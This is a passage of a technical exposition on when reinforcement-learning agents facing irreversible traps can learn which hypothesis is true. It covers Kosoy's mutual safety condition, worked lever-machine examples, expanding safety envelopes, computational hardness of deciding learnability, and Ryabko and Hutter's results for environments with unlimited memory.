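This advisor has no information about which hypothesis is true and behaves the same way under all of them. It is still ε-sane under every hypothesis k, for any ε below 1/N. Every action it might take is πᵢ(s) for some i, and πᵢ(s) is in A⁰ₖ(s) by mutual safety. One of the N policies is πₖ, so the advisor takes an optimal action under k with probability at least 1/N.

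Kosoy's corollary therefore applies, and the regret tends to zero under every hypothesis. But the agent can simulate this advisor itself, since σ consists only of a list of known policies and a random draw. Whenever the algorithm delegates, the agent makes the draw and takes the resulting action. The states and rewards have the same probabilities as before, so the regret is unchanged. Therefore, every finite, mutually safe class of finite Markov decision processes is learnable. Bayes-optimal policies also learn such a class, for any prior that gives every hypothesis positive probability.

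In fact, the algorithm never delegates in this case. The imaginary advisor might take any of the actions π₁(s), …, π_N(s) under any hypothesis, so the check in step 2 always succeeds. What remains is ordinary posterior sampling with a rule for dropping unlikely hypotheses. The delegation term in Kosoy's bound disappears, and choosing η and T again to balance the other three terms gives a regret under every hypothesis of at most a constant times

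(N⁵ ln N · (t̄ + 1) · (1−γ))^(1/4).

The exponent 1/4 is probably not the best possible. *Dimensional regret without resets*, another of Kosoy's 2018 notes, studies posterior sampling in environments without traps and obtains regret of order √((1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ))). At γ = 0.9999 this factor is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for (1−γ)^(1/4). However, the note assumes that V⁰ is the same in every state, so no sequence of events can change the agent's long-run prospects. It lists the weaker assumption that every action is value-preserving as a direction for further work.

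### The converse

Conversely, suppose some policy σ is ε-sane under every hypothesis in a class, for some ε > 0. Take any hypothesis i and state s. Since σ is sane under i, it takes some action a in A∗ᵢ(s) with positive probability. Sane policies take only value-preserving actions, and σ is also sane under every other hypothesis j, so a is in A⁰ⱼ(s). Setting πᵢ(s) = a at each state gives the policies that mutual safety requires.

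A finite class is therefore mutually safe if and only if a single policy is sane under all its hypotheses. For (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.9, pit), tossing a coin between levers 1 and 2 is such a policy. For (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9), no such policy exists, because a sane policy must sometimes pull lever 1 under the first hypothesis and never pull it under the second. The advisor in the earlier example could be sane in both cases only because it behaved differently in each.

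A policy can be sane without learning. Tossing a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2 has a regret of 0.2γ, which does not shrink to zero as γ approaches one. Kosoy notes that an agent that always delegated to an advisor with such a policy might never improve.

### Why testing does no lasting damage

During posterior sampling, the agent may follow the policy of one false hypothesis after another. Each policy is safe when followed on its own, but this does not immediately imply that a mixture of them is safe.

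Mutual safety rules out lasting damage from the mixture because it is a condition on single actions at single states. Suppose hypothesis k is true, and recall that V⁰ₖ(s) is the best long-run average reward still attainable from state s. Whichever policy the agent is following, its next action is value-preserving under k. The expected V⁰ₖ of the next state therefore equals the V⁰ₖ of the current one. The same holds for the step after that, and so on, which gives

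E[V⁰ₖ(sₙ)] = V⁰ₖ(s₀) for every n.

Probabilists call such a quantity a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets, whose expected value never changes. Kosoy's proof uses this fact to show that changing course at the end of each episode loses only an amount of order tₖ(1−γ). If some action lowered V⁰ₖ even slightly on average, repeating it could use up the agent's prospects, and nothing it learned later would restore them.

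V⁰ can still fall in a particular run. Suppose that under the true hypothesis the agent can either keep a machine that pays 0.5 per step or permanently exchange it for one that is equally likely to pay 0.9 per step forever or 0.1 per step forever. Both choices are value-preserving because each has a long-run value of 0.5. An agent that makes the exchange and gets the worse machine loses 0.4 per step forever. This loss does not count as regret, because regret compares expected values and the better machine was equally likely. Anyone who cares about the worst outcome as well as the average would need a stronger condition, such as the constant V⁰ in *Dimensional regret without resets*.

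### Two good levers and a pit

For the pair (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.9, pit), the agent can reuse the earlier test of a hundred pulls per lever at γ = 0.9999, as long as it never pulls lever 3.

The hundred pulls of the worse lever add at most 0.004 to the regret. The probability that the worse lever wins at least as often as the better one is at most e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of independent random numbers falls far from its mean. The total regret is therefore about 0.004 under either hypothesis. The same test would be a poor choice at γ = 0.99, where it could add about 0.25 to the regret if the agent tested the worse lever first.

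Posterior sampling usually needs fewer pulls. Each win on lever 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each loss divides them by 5. If the first hypothesis is true and the agent wins on 18 of its first 20 pulls of lever 1, the odds rise from one to one to about 1,600 to one. Pulls of lever 2 are informative too, so the agent learns even while it follows the wrong policy.

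The general bound is much weaker than these figures because it has to cover every pair of finite processes with the same slopes, including pairs that are far harder to tell apart. With N = 2, t̄ = 0.9 and γ = 0.9999, the formula for the case without delegation gives 0.25 times an unspecified constant. The bound establishes that regret vanishes, but a direct calculation gives a better estimate of the regret for a particular machine.

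### Banning every suspect action

A simpler view of the result also extends it. Suppose that in each state the agent avoids every action that is a trap under at least one hypothesis. In a mutually safe class, the agent loses nothing in the limit by doing this, because the restriction still allows at least one optimal policy for each hypothesis.

The relaxed version of mutual safety, which only requires that the ban leave at least one action at every state and keep V⁰ unchanged, also makes a finite class learnable. Every action that remains after the ban was value-preserving before it, and still is because V⁰ has not changed. The remaining processes therefore have no traps, so they are mutually safe and the agent can learn them. (If the theorem needs the same actions at every state, one can treat a banned action as a second name for an allowed one.) The agent's regret against the original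 benchmark also includes any value the ban removed, but this amount tends to zero because it is the difference between two values with the same limit V⁰.

This covers the machine whose third lever gives a one-time bonus under one hypothesis and leads to the pit under another. An agent that never pulls lever 3 misses only the bonus and can learn which of the other two levers is better.

Kosoy's 2017 note already allowed some of this freedom. Near γ = 1, one can expand V and Q in powers of 1−γ, and the note requires the advisor's good action to be best only in the first two terms of that expansion. Pulling lever 1 instead of lever 3 delays the bonus by one step, which reduces the value by 0.1γ(1−γ)². This loss first appears in the third term, so lever 1 qualifies even though it is not Blackwell-optimal.

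### Safety along each policy's own path is not enough

The weaker condition that checks each policy only at the states it visits under its own hypothesis does not guarantee learnability. In the example with two rooms, an agent could avoid trouble by staying with one policy until the evidence refuted that policy's hypothesis, but this strategy can fail when there are three hypotheses.

Suppose an agent begins in a state where it can stay or go. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step under all three hypotheses. Going takes the agent to a room it can't return from and gives no reward on arrival. In the room, the agent can take action z, which leaves it where it is, or go through one of two doors that lock behind it.

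| Action in the room | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 per step | 0 per step | 0 per step |
| Door X | 0 for ever | 0.5 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Door Y | 0 for ever | 0 for ever | 0.5 for ever |

Under hypothesis 1, the best policy is to go and then repeat z. Under hypotheses 2 and 3, the best policy is to stay, because going wastes at least one step and doesn't lead to anything better than 0.5.

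Each policy is safe along its own path. Staying does no permanent damage under hypothesis 1, since the agent can still go later. Going does no permanent damage under hypothesis 2 or 3, since one of the doors still leads to 0.5 per step in each case. Action z is also safe because it leaves both doors available. The full condition fails inside the room, where door X is the only optimal action under hypothesis 2 but a trap under hypothesis 3.

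An agent that stays forever never finds out whether hypothesis 1 is true. If it goes, it can find out by trying z once. But if z gives no reward, the agent must choose a door without any evidence about which is good, like the agent at the two buttons.

To find the best guarantee, let g be the expected share of the discounted future that remains when the agent goes. An agent that goes at once has g close to 1, and one that never goes has g = 0. While the agent stays, it observes the same things under all three hypotheses, so g is the same under each. Ignoring terms that vanish as γ approaches one, the regret under hypothesis 1 is at least (1−g)/2, because the agent earns 0.5 instead of 1 until it goes. Under hypotheses 2 and 3, the agent loses nothing before it goes. Afterwards, a door that yields 0.5 under one of them yields nothing under the other, so the two regrets add up to at least g/2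 and one of them is at least g/4.

The larger of (1−g)/2 and g/4 is smallest when they are equal, at g = 2/3, where both are 1/6. The agent can reach this limit by going with probability 2/3 on the first step, trying z once, and choosing a door uniformly at random if z gives no reward. No policy does better, so the best worst-case regret tends to 1/6 and the class is not learnable.

The example needs a third hypothesis because with only two, refuting one would leave the agent certain of the other, and it would know which door to take. With three, the policy for hypothesis 1 safely leads the agent to a room where hypotheses 2 and 3 conflict. The full condition rules this out because it also applies to the policies for hypotheses 2 and 3 inside the room, even though neither policy leads there.

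### Infinitely many hypotheses

The result extends to any countable class whose hypotheses all share the same finite sets of states and actions. Every finite subset of a mutually safe class is also mutually safe, because removing hypotheses only removes requirements. Each finite subset is therefore learnable, and the theorem on finite subsets in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then implies that the whole class is learnable.

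The imaginary advisor can also be adapted to this case. It cannot choose uniformly from an infinite list of policies, so it instead chooses uniformly among the actions that are value-preserving under every hypothesis. Each state has at most |A| such actions, and under mutual safety they include an optimal action for each hypothesis. The advisor is therefore ε-sane under every hypothesis in the class for any ε below 1/|A|. The 2017 note on sane advisors proves that countable classes are learnable when all the advisors share one value of ε, so the same conclusion follows.

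If an infinite class violates mutual safety, so does some subset of at most |A| + 1 of its hypotheses. Suppose the condition fails for hypothesis i at state s. Then each optimal action of i at s is a trap under some other hypothesis. Choosing one such hypothesis for each of these actions, and adding i, gives the subset.

The (1−γ)^(1/4) rate for finite classes does not carry over to infinite ones. The learner for an infinite class considers only the first n hypotheses on its list, and n grows as γ approaches one. If the slopes tₖ and the Blackwell thresholds stay within fixed limits across the class, n can grow very slowly, and the regret under each hypothesis eventually falls almost as fast as in the finite case. Hypotheses further down the list are considered only when γ is closer to one. Without such limits, the γ required can be arbitrarily close to one.

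For example, suppose a machine has two levers. Under hypothesis Aₖ, lever 1 wins with probability 0.9 and lever 2 jams the machine. The jam clears with probability 2⁻ᵏ at each step, after which the agent can pull again. Hypothesis Bₖ is the same with the levers exchanged. The class contains Aₖ and Bₖ for every positive integer k. Every jam ends eventually, so no action is a trap and the class is mutually safe.

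At γ = 0.9999 and k = 20, a jam lasts about a million steps on average, a hundred times the effective horizon. The agent has no evidence to distinguish A₂₀ from B₂₀ on its first pull, and a wrong guess loses about 0.89 of value, so its regret under one of the two is at least 0.44, whatever its policy. If γ rises far enough, a jam of a million steps becomes short relative to the effective horizon and the regret under both hypotheses falls towards zero, but by then k = 40 poses the same problem. The regret under each hypothesis tends to zero, as learnability requires, but at every γ some hypothesis in the class has a regret of more than 0.44.

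## Can a class be learned when the condition fails?

A finite class can fail the mutual safety condition and still be learnable. Mutual safety lets an agent try each hypothesis's best policy without lasting damage, but that is only one way to find out which hypothesis is true. If actions that are harmless under every hypothesis provide enough evidence to identify the true one, the agent can put off the risky actions until it knows which of them are harmful.

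Mutual safety fails for all four pairs of lever machines below. The worst-case regret is the larger of the agent's two regrets, one for each machine in the pair, under the policy that minimizes this larger value.

| Pair | Levers safe under both | Worst-case regret as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9) | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.6, 0.9) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 1, 2 | 0 |
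| (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, pit) | 2 | 2/9 |

### A harmless lever that reveals nothing

Lever 2 is the only lever that is safe under both (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9). It wins half the time under either hypothesis, so pulling it never gives the agent evidence about which one is true. To earn 0.9 per step, the agent has to pull lever 1 or lever 3 with only the evidence it had at the start.

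Let g₁ be the expected share of the discounted future that remains when the agent leaves lever 2 for lever 1, and let g₃ be the same for lever 3. (A run in which the agent never takes that way out counts as zero.) Neither number depends on which hypothesis is true. While it stays, it earns 0.4 per step less than the best lever would pay. If it leaves by the wrong lever, it loses 0.9 per step from then on. Ignoring terms that vanish as γ approaches one, the regrets are therefore at least

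0.4(1 − g₁ − g₃) + 0.9g₃ under (0.9, 0.5, pit), and

0.4(1 − g₁ − g₃) + 0.9g₁ under (pit, 0.5, 0.9).

The regrets under the two hypotheses add up to 0.8 + 0.1(g₁ + g₃), so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. An agent that always pulls lever 2 achieves this minimum of 0.4. An agent that tosses a coin between levers 1 and 3 has a regret of 0.45 under each hypothesis.

### A harmless lever that tells the hypotheses apart

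If the second hypothesis is instead (pit, 0.6, 0.9), mutual safety still fails in both directions, because lever 1 leads to the pit under the second hypothesis and lever 3 leads to it under the first. But lever 2 now wins 50 percent of the time under the first hypothesis and 60 percent under the second.

Suppose γ = 0.99999 and the agent tests lever 2 with 2,000 pulls. It then switches to lever 3 if it has won more than 55 percent of the pulls, and to lever 1 otherwise. The test adds at most 0.4 × 2,000 × 0.00001 = 0.008 to the regret. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The total regret is below 0.01 under either hypothesis, and it tends to zero if the agent lengthens the test slowly enough as γ approaches one.

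The smaller the difference between the hypotheses, the longer the test has to be. If lever 2 won with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, an equally reliable test would take 200,000 pulls, which is twice the effective horizon at γ = 0.99999. At γ = 0.9999999, the loss from the same test would be only 0.008. The pair is therefore learnable for any positive difference, however small, and unlearnable if the difference is zero. There is no such jump at a fixed discount rate. Raskin and Sankur find the same scaling for general pairs of Markov decision processes. When the probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability 1−ε needs a memory of order at most log(1/ε)/η², where η is the smallest positive difference between the transition probabilities of the two processes.

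*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with 52 hypotheses. One card has been removed from a standard deck, and the player must name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle any number of times, but a guess ends the game. Each guess is right under one hypothesis and ruinous under the other 51, so mutual safety fails badly. The class is still learnable because looking at cards is harmless. Seeing all 51 remaining cards takes about 230 looks on average, and the player then knows which card is missing.

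In the second version, the deck contains one duplicate card instead. The player can then never be certain of the answer, but by looking enough times and naming the card that has come up most often, they can make the chance of an error as small as desired. This is enough for learnability, since regret only has to vanish in the limit.

### Trying the more hopeful hypothesis first

If the two hypotheses are (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), lever 2 again reveals nothing, but the agent can safely try lever 1. Lever 1 is best under the first hypothesis and does no lasting damage under the second, which has no traps. Lever 3 is best under the second hypothesis but leads to the pit under the first, so safety holds in only one direction.

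The agent should start with lever 1. If it wins about 90 percent of the time, the agent has no reason to try anything else, because under the other hypothesis no lever wins more than 80 percent of the time. If it wins about half the time, (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) is true and lever 3 is safe. A test of 100 pulls has at most an e⁻⁸ chance of leading to the wrong conclusion, about one in 3,000, and adds at most 0.003 to the regret at γ = 0.9999.

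The same reasoning works for longer lists. Suppose the hypotheses in a finite class of lever machines are ranked from highest to lowest by the winning probability of their best lever. The class is learnable if the best lever under each hypothesis avoids the pit under every hypothesis further down the list. The agent works down the list, tests each hypothesis's best lever, and stops when a lever wins as often as its hypothesis predicts. No lever it tests before reaching the true hypothesis can drop it into the pit. If it stops before then, it has found a lever that wins at least as often as the best lever under the true hypothesis.

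*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that explore in this way. At each step, the optimistic agent finds the pair of policy and remaining hypothesis that gives the highest value, and takes that policy's next action. It keeps a hypothesis only if its likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis assigns to everything observed so far, is at least a fraction z of the highest likelihood.

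For (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), this rule starts with lever 1. With z = 0.001, the agent drops (0.9, 0.5, pit) after at most 17 pulls on average if (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) is true. If (0.9, 0.5, pit) is true, the chance that the agent ever drops it and pulls lever 3 is at most 1 in 1,000. Both regrets go to zero as γ approaches 1 if z shrinks in proportion to 1−γ.

Optimism fails if the hypothesis with the higher achievable reward is also the one whose optimal policy is dangerous. Given (0.8, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), an optimistic agent begins with lever 3, which puts it in the pit if the first hypothesis is true. Yet the pair is learnable, because a few hundred pulls of lever 1 would have safely distinguished the two hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter's guarantees do not rule out this outcome, because they only concern how well the agent acts given the history so far. Kosoy has suggested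 that an agent should be optimistic when resolving its uncertainty would lose little reward and pessimistic when it would lose a lot.

Safety also holds in one direction for (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, pit). Lever 2 is best under the second hypothesis and harmless under the first. But here the safe policy is the optimal one for the hypothesis with the lower best reward. It earns 0.5 per step under both hypotheses, so the agent never learns whether it could earn more.

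Let g be the expected share of the discounted future that remains when the agent first pulls lever 1. In the limit, the regret under (0.9, 0.5, pit) is at least 0.4(1−g), because the agent earns 0.5 instead of 0.9 before that pull. Under (pit, 0.5, pit) it is at least 0.5g, because the agent loses everything after that pull. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at g = 4/9, where both equal 2/9. The agent attains a regret of 2/9 by pulling lever 1 on its first step with probability 4/9 and otherwise staying with lever 2 for ever.

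These examples lead to an exact rule for a pair of lever machines that each have at least one lever that avoids the pit. The pair is learnable if and only if some lever avoids the pit under both hypotheses and either wins with a different probability under each or is the best lever under both. If no such lever exists, the levers that are safe under both hypotheses provide no evidence, and under at least one hypothesis they all win less often than the best lever. Every other lever risks the pit under at least one hypothesis.

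### When the more hopeful hypothesis changes

Trying the more hopeful hypothesis first also works for any two finite processes with deterministic transitions, if the best policy for that hypothesis is safe under the other. The agent follows this policy until it sees a transition that the hypothesis rules out. If it never sees one, it earns as much as it would if the hypothesis were true. Otherwise, it sees one within as many steps as there are states, and can then switch to the best policy for the other hypothesis with a loss that vanishes in the limit.

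Random transitions can break this argument, because the hypothesis that is more hopeful at the start may not be more hopeful in the state that the agent reaches. Suppose that the agent's first step takes it to one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2, and that it cannot leave. The levers in the rooms have these chances of winning:

| | Hypothesis i | Hypothesis j |
|---|---|---|
| Left room, either lever | 1 | 0.4 |
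| Right room, lever 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right room, lever 2 | pit | 0.9 |

From the start, the best policy averages 0.75 per step under i and 0.65 under j. The best policy for i pulls lever 1 in the right room, which is safe under j. So the best policy for the hypothesis with the higher average is safe under the other, as in (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.8).

But in the right room the agent can get 0.9 if j is true but only 0.5 if i is true. Lever 1 is now the cautious choice and reveals nothing, while lever 2 leads to the pit if i is true. The agent does best there by pulling lever 2 with probability 4/9, which gives a regret of 2/9 under either hypothesis. It enters that room half the time, so its worst-case regret tends to 1/9 and the class is not learnable.

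V⁰ stays constant only on average along a value-preserving path, and in this example a single random step reverses the ranking. Lever machines avoid this problem because their random transitions all start and end in "win" or "lose", which have the same V⁰.

### Expanding the set of safe actions

Sunehag and Hutter also consider an agent that first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under at least one hypothesis in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. They note that this can rule out the best action, and that it would rule out both of two buttons like A and B. If the hypotheses are (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.6, 0.9), a permanent ban would confine the agent to lever 2 even after 2,000 pulls had shown which of the other levers was safe.

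Kosoy has outlined a procedure that lifts such bans as evidence comes in, which she calls an expanding safety envelope. It has four steps:

1. Whoever designs the agent labels each hypothesis k with a set Fₖ of actions at each state. Every action in the set must be value-preserving under k, and at least one at each state must be Blackwell-optimal under k. The largest possible choice is the full set A⁰ₖ(s).
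2. The agent finds the actions that belong to the sets of all remaining hypotheses and explores by choosing among them at random. If it can reach a state that has no such action, the procedure fails.
3. Random exploration of a finite process eventually settles in a group of states that the agent visits again and again. The agent measures how often each action there leads to each next state, and drops the hypotheses that predict different frequencies.
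4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may belong to all the remaining sets. The agent returns to step 2 with this larger choice, and stops when a round adds nothing new.

As long as the agent does not mistakenly drop the true hypothesis, every exploratory step is value-preserving, so any fixed number of these steps loses no value in the limit.

Suppose the hypotheses are (0.5, pit, 0.9), (0.6, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7, pit). Only lever 1 is safe under all three. If it wins half the time, the first hypothesis is true and the agent can move to lever 3. If it wins 60 percent of the time, the agent can drop the first hypothesis, which was the only reason to avoid lever 2. Lever 2 wins with probability 0.5 under the second hypothesis and 0.7 under the third, so the agent can pull it to learn whether lever 3 is safe. At γ = 0.99999, 2,000 pulls of lever 1 followed, if necessary, by 500 pulls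 of lever 2 keep the regret below 0.01 under every hypothesis.

A single round is enough when the class is mutually safe. If Fₖ(s) is the full set A⁰ₖ(s), mutual safety means that the common actions at every state include an optimal one for each hypothesis. The agent then never reaches a state without a common action, and never has to wait for a ban to end before following a best policy. Once exploration has settled in a group of states, the remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about every common action there, so the same policy earns the most using common actions under all of them. Because the common actions allow an optimal policy for the true hypothesis, this policy is optimal. This gives a second proof, without posterior sampling, that finite, mutually safe classes are learnable.

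The procedure fails immediately for the class (pit, 0.5, 0.9), (0.9, pit, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9, pit), because every lever leads to the pit under one of the hypotheses. The agent's first pull risks the pit whichever lever it chooses, and its worst-case regret tends to 0.3. Any two of these hypotheses are learnable together, so checking pairs is not enough to establish that a class is learnable. The first two, for example, share lever 3, which is safe under both and wins 90 percent of the time under the first and 50 percent under the second.

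For finite classes of lever machines, the procedure with full labels succeeds exactly when the class is learnable, provided that each hypothesis has a lever that avoids the pit. If the procedure stops without finding a lever that is best under every remaining hypothesis, those hypotheses agree about every lever that avoids the pit under all of them. The agent cannot tell them apart without risking the pit, as with (0.9, 0.5, pit) and (pit, 0.5, 0.9), so no other method could do better in the limit.

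In more complicated environments the procedure can miss a solution. Suppose the agent must first choose between two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a machine described by (0.9, 0.5, pit) or (pit, 0.6, 0.9), depending on the hypothesis. The right door leads to a machine described by (0.9, 0.5, pit) or (pit, 0.5, 0.9). Both doors are value-preserving, because an agent that knew the true hypothesis could earn 0.9 per step behind either. A planner would choose the left door and pull the middle lever to learn which outer lever was safe. Random exploration takes the right door half the time, and the agent then has no safe way to find out.

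Kosoy argues that a computer can predict in polynomial time whether the procedure will succeed. In the first round, the groups of states in which exploration might settle cannot overlap. In later rounds, one can merge overlapping groups, since an agent that reaches any state in a group can explore the rest. The number of groups to track therefore never exceeds the number of states. She leaves open what regret bound the procedure would achieve. She also suggests applying it to serious but reversible mistakes, such as a long jam, so that a guarantee need not depend on the worst mistake the agent could make.

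### How hard it is to recognise a learnable class

A planner that chooses its experiments well can learn classes that random exploration cannot, but finding the right experiments may take a very long search. Kosoy states that deciding whether a class is learnable is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, including thousands of well-studied search problems.

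One can prove this with 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. The task is to set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables, and holds if at least one of them has its specified value.

A list of N clauses can be turned into a learning problem in which the agent passes through n stages and sets one variable at each. Each clause has its own hypothesis, under which the first choice that makes the clause true takes the agent to a state with reward 1 forever. Any other choice leads to the next stage or, at the last stage, to the pit.

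Until the agent succeeds, it observes only that it has moved to the next stage. Its policy therefore amounts to a list of n settings, which it may pick at random. If some list satisfies every clause, an agent that follows it succeeds under every hypothesis, and its regret vanishes as γ approaches one. If no list does, every list fails under at least one hypothesis, so the N regrets add up to at least 1 and the largest is at least 1/N. The class is therefore learnable if and only if all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

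The problem becomes harder still if the environment sets some of the variables by coin flips that the agent can see. Deciding learnability then amounts to evaluating a quantified Boolean formula, which is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

This agrees with published results on a closely related question. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, an agent that knew the truth could, with probability one, reach a state that gives reward 1 forever. The class is then learnable exactly when, for every ε > 0, a single policy reaches such a state with probability at least 1−ε under all the hypotheses. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether such policies exist is PSPACE-complete, for a broader family of goals. Their lower bound comes from *Robust Almost-Sure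 Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), which requires a policy that succeeds with probability exactly one. According to *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024), that proof uses only processes without cycles. In such processes the agent has finitely many ways to act before the outcome is settled, so if some policy succeeds with probability at least 1−ε for every ε > 0, then some policy succeeds with probability one.

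The difficulty comes from the number of hypotheses. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed number of hypotheses. They attribute the difficulty to the order in which the agent can rule hypotheses out, since an experiment that is safe after the agent rules out one hypothesis may be ruinous before then.

Calculating the best achievable regret is harder than checking whether it is zero. Raskin and Sankur prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single policy can reach a goal with given probabilities under two hypotheses, even when the only cycles are states that the agent can never leave. The best policy may also need randomness, as with the probability of 4/9 above. Chatterjee and colleagues show that randomness is unnecessary when the probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1 under every hypothesis.

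The Bayes-optimal policy would learn any learnable class without first checking that it is learnable, but traps make this policy hard to compute even approximately. In the 3-SAT construction with equal prior weights, the policy's value tends to the largest fraction of clauses that can be satisfied at once. Distinguishing a value of 1 from 1−1/N is therefore NP-hard, which matches a bound of order 1/N on approximation accuracy that Kosoy has reported. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from lists in which barely more than 7/8 of them can. A polynomial-time method that always came within 0.1 of the Bayes-optimal value would make that distinction, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

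The agent avoids both difficulties in a finite, mutually safe class. Checking the condition takes polynomial time, and posterior sampling approaches the Bayes-optimal value while planning for only one hypothesis at a time.

None of these lower bounds relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP about how long some problems take to solve. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis.

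Kosoy asks how hard it is to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the expanding safety envelope succeeds. She speculates that the unique games conjecture might imply that finding the best set is intractable, while an efficient algorithm could find one that is nearly as good. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is, roughly, that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, and Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) notes that it comes with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. A hardness result derived from the conjecture would now depend only on P ≠ NP, but Kosoy's proposed connection is still speculative.

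## Does the result hold when the environment has unlimited memory?

The result does not hold for environments with unlimited memory under the condition as stated so far. The theorem for mutually safe classes assumes that every hypothesis is a finite Markov decision process, and its proof relies heavily on that assumption. In an environment with unlimited memory, the next reward can depend on everything the agent has done. One can treat the environment as a decision process by taking the whole history as the state, but then there are infinitely many states and none occurs twice. Values may not converge as γ approaches one, and losses that stay small in a finite process can accumulate.

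### Values that never settle

The definition of a trap depends on V⁰, the limit of the best attainable value. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a stream of rewards with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Its running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2013) cites a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood which implies that, if the agent has no choices, the average converges if and only if the discounted value does. So V⁰ does not exist for this stream, although the discounted value swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503. If each run is 1,000 times as long as the one before, the discounted value swings between about 0.01 and 0.99.

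Suppose the agent's first action commits it permanently either to this second stream or to its mirror image, with 0s and 1s exchanged. However close γ comes to one, there are still discount rates at which the second stream is worth almost 1 and its mirror image almost 0, and others at which these values are reversed. The wrong choice can lose 0.98, but neither action can be classified under the definition as a trap or as value-preserving. There is also no Blackwell-optimal policy.

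Renault proves that discounted values converge uniformly across states exactly when, for every tolerance, finitely many of the value functions approximate all the others to within that tolerance. This condition always holds when the set of states is finite. With infinitely many states, the value may converge from each state but not uniformly, and this matters more for learning than cases where the value doesn't converge at all.

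### Recovering fast enough

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for conditions that make learning possible when the environment may depend on the past in any way. They say a policy learns a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its long-run average reward reaches the best attainable level with probability one.

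In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) first require environments to be recoverable, meaning that no finite sequence of actions lowers the best attainable average reward. Recoverability alone is not enough, because recovery may take longer and longer. In one example, slot machines stand in an endless row, and the agent moves one place per step without earning anything. If only the first machine pays, an agent that has walked n places away needs n steps to get back. For a countable class of recoverable environments, they show that some policy's average reward repeatedly comes close to the best attainable, but it may fall far below that in between.

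They therefore add that after k arbitrary actions the agent must be able to return to the optimal level of reward in o(k) steps, meaning a number of steps whose ratio to k tends to zero. Environments with this property are value-stable. Formally, there must be a sequence of target rewards whose average tends to the best attainable average. After every history of k steps, some policy must then satisfy

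P(shortfall over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε).

The shortfall is the sum of the target rewards minus the sum of the rewards received. For each ε > 0, d(k, ε)/k must tend to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite. Ryabko and Hutter explain this by comparing a person who has acted optimally from the start with one who learns what the environment is only after making k arbitrary moves. The second must be able to catch up with the first, apart from a loss that is small compared with k. For example, if d(k) = √k, the agent may lose the reward of a thousand steps after a million bad steps.

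Their theorem states that for every countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy attains the best average reward in all of them. The policy follows one hypothesis and periodically tries another with a higher predicted average, until the evidence rules out one of the two. Because recovery is fast, the share of reward lost to these trials shrinks to zero.

Recoverable and value-stable environments differ only when there are infinitely many states. In a finite Markov decision process, if the agent can recover from every state, one bound on the expected recovery time covers them all, so the extra requirement of value stability is already met.

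### In what sense fast recovery is necessary

Ryabko and Hutter show that their theorem fails if k replaces o(k). Their counterexample has two actions, a and b. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, action a always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment 0, action b always gives 0. In environment s, where s is any positive integer, b gives 1 whenever the agent has taken a at least s times and its longest unbroken run of b exceeds the number of times it has taken a. Otherwise b gives 0.

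An agent that knows it is in environment s can unlock the higher reward at any time, but after k steps this may take about k more steps. A policy that succeeds in every environment s must keep taking b in longer and longer runs, because s could be larger than anything it has tested. In environment 0, the agent has spent more than half its steps on b by the end of each run, so its average reward is below 1/4 instead of 1/2. This happens infinitely often, so no policy learns the class.

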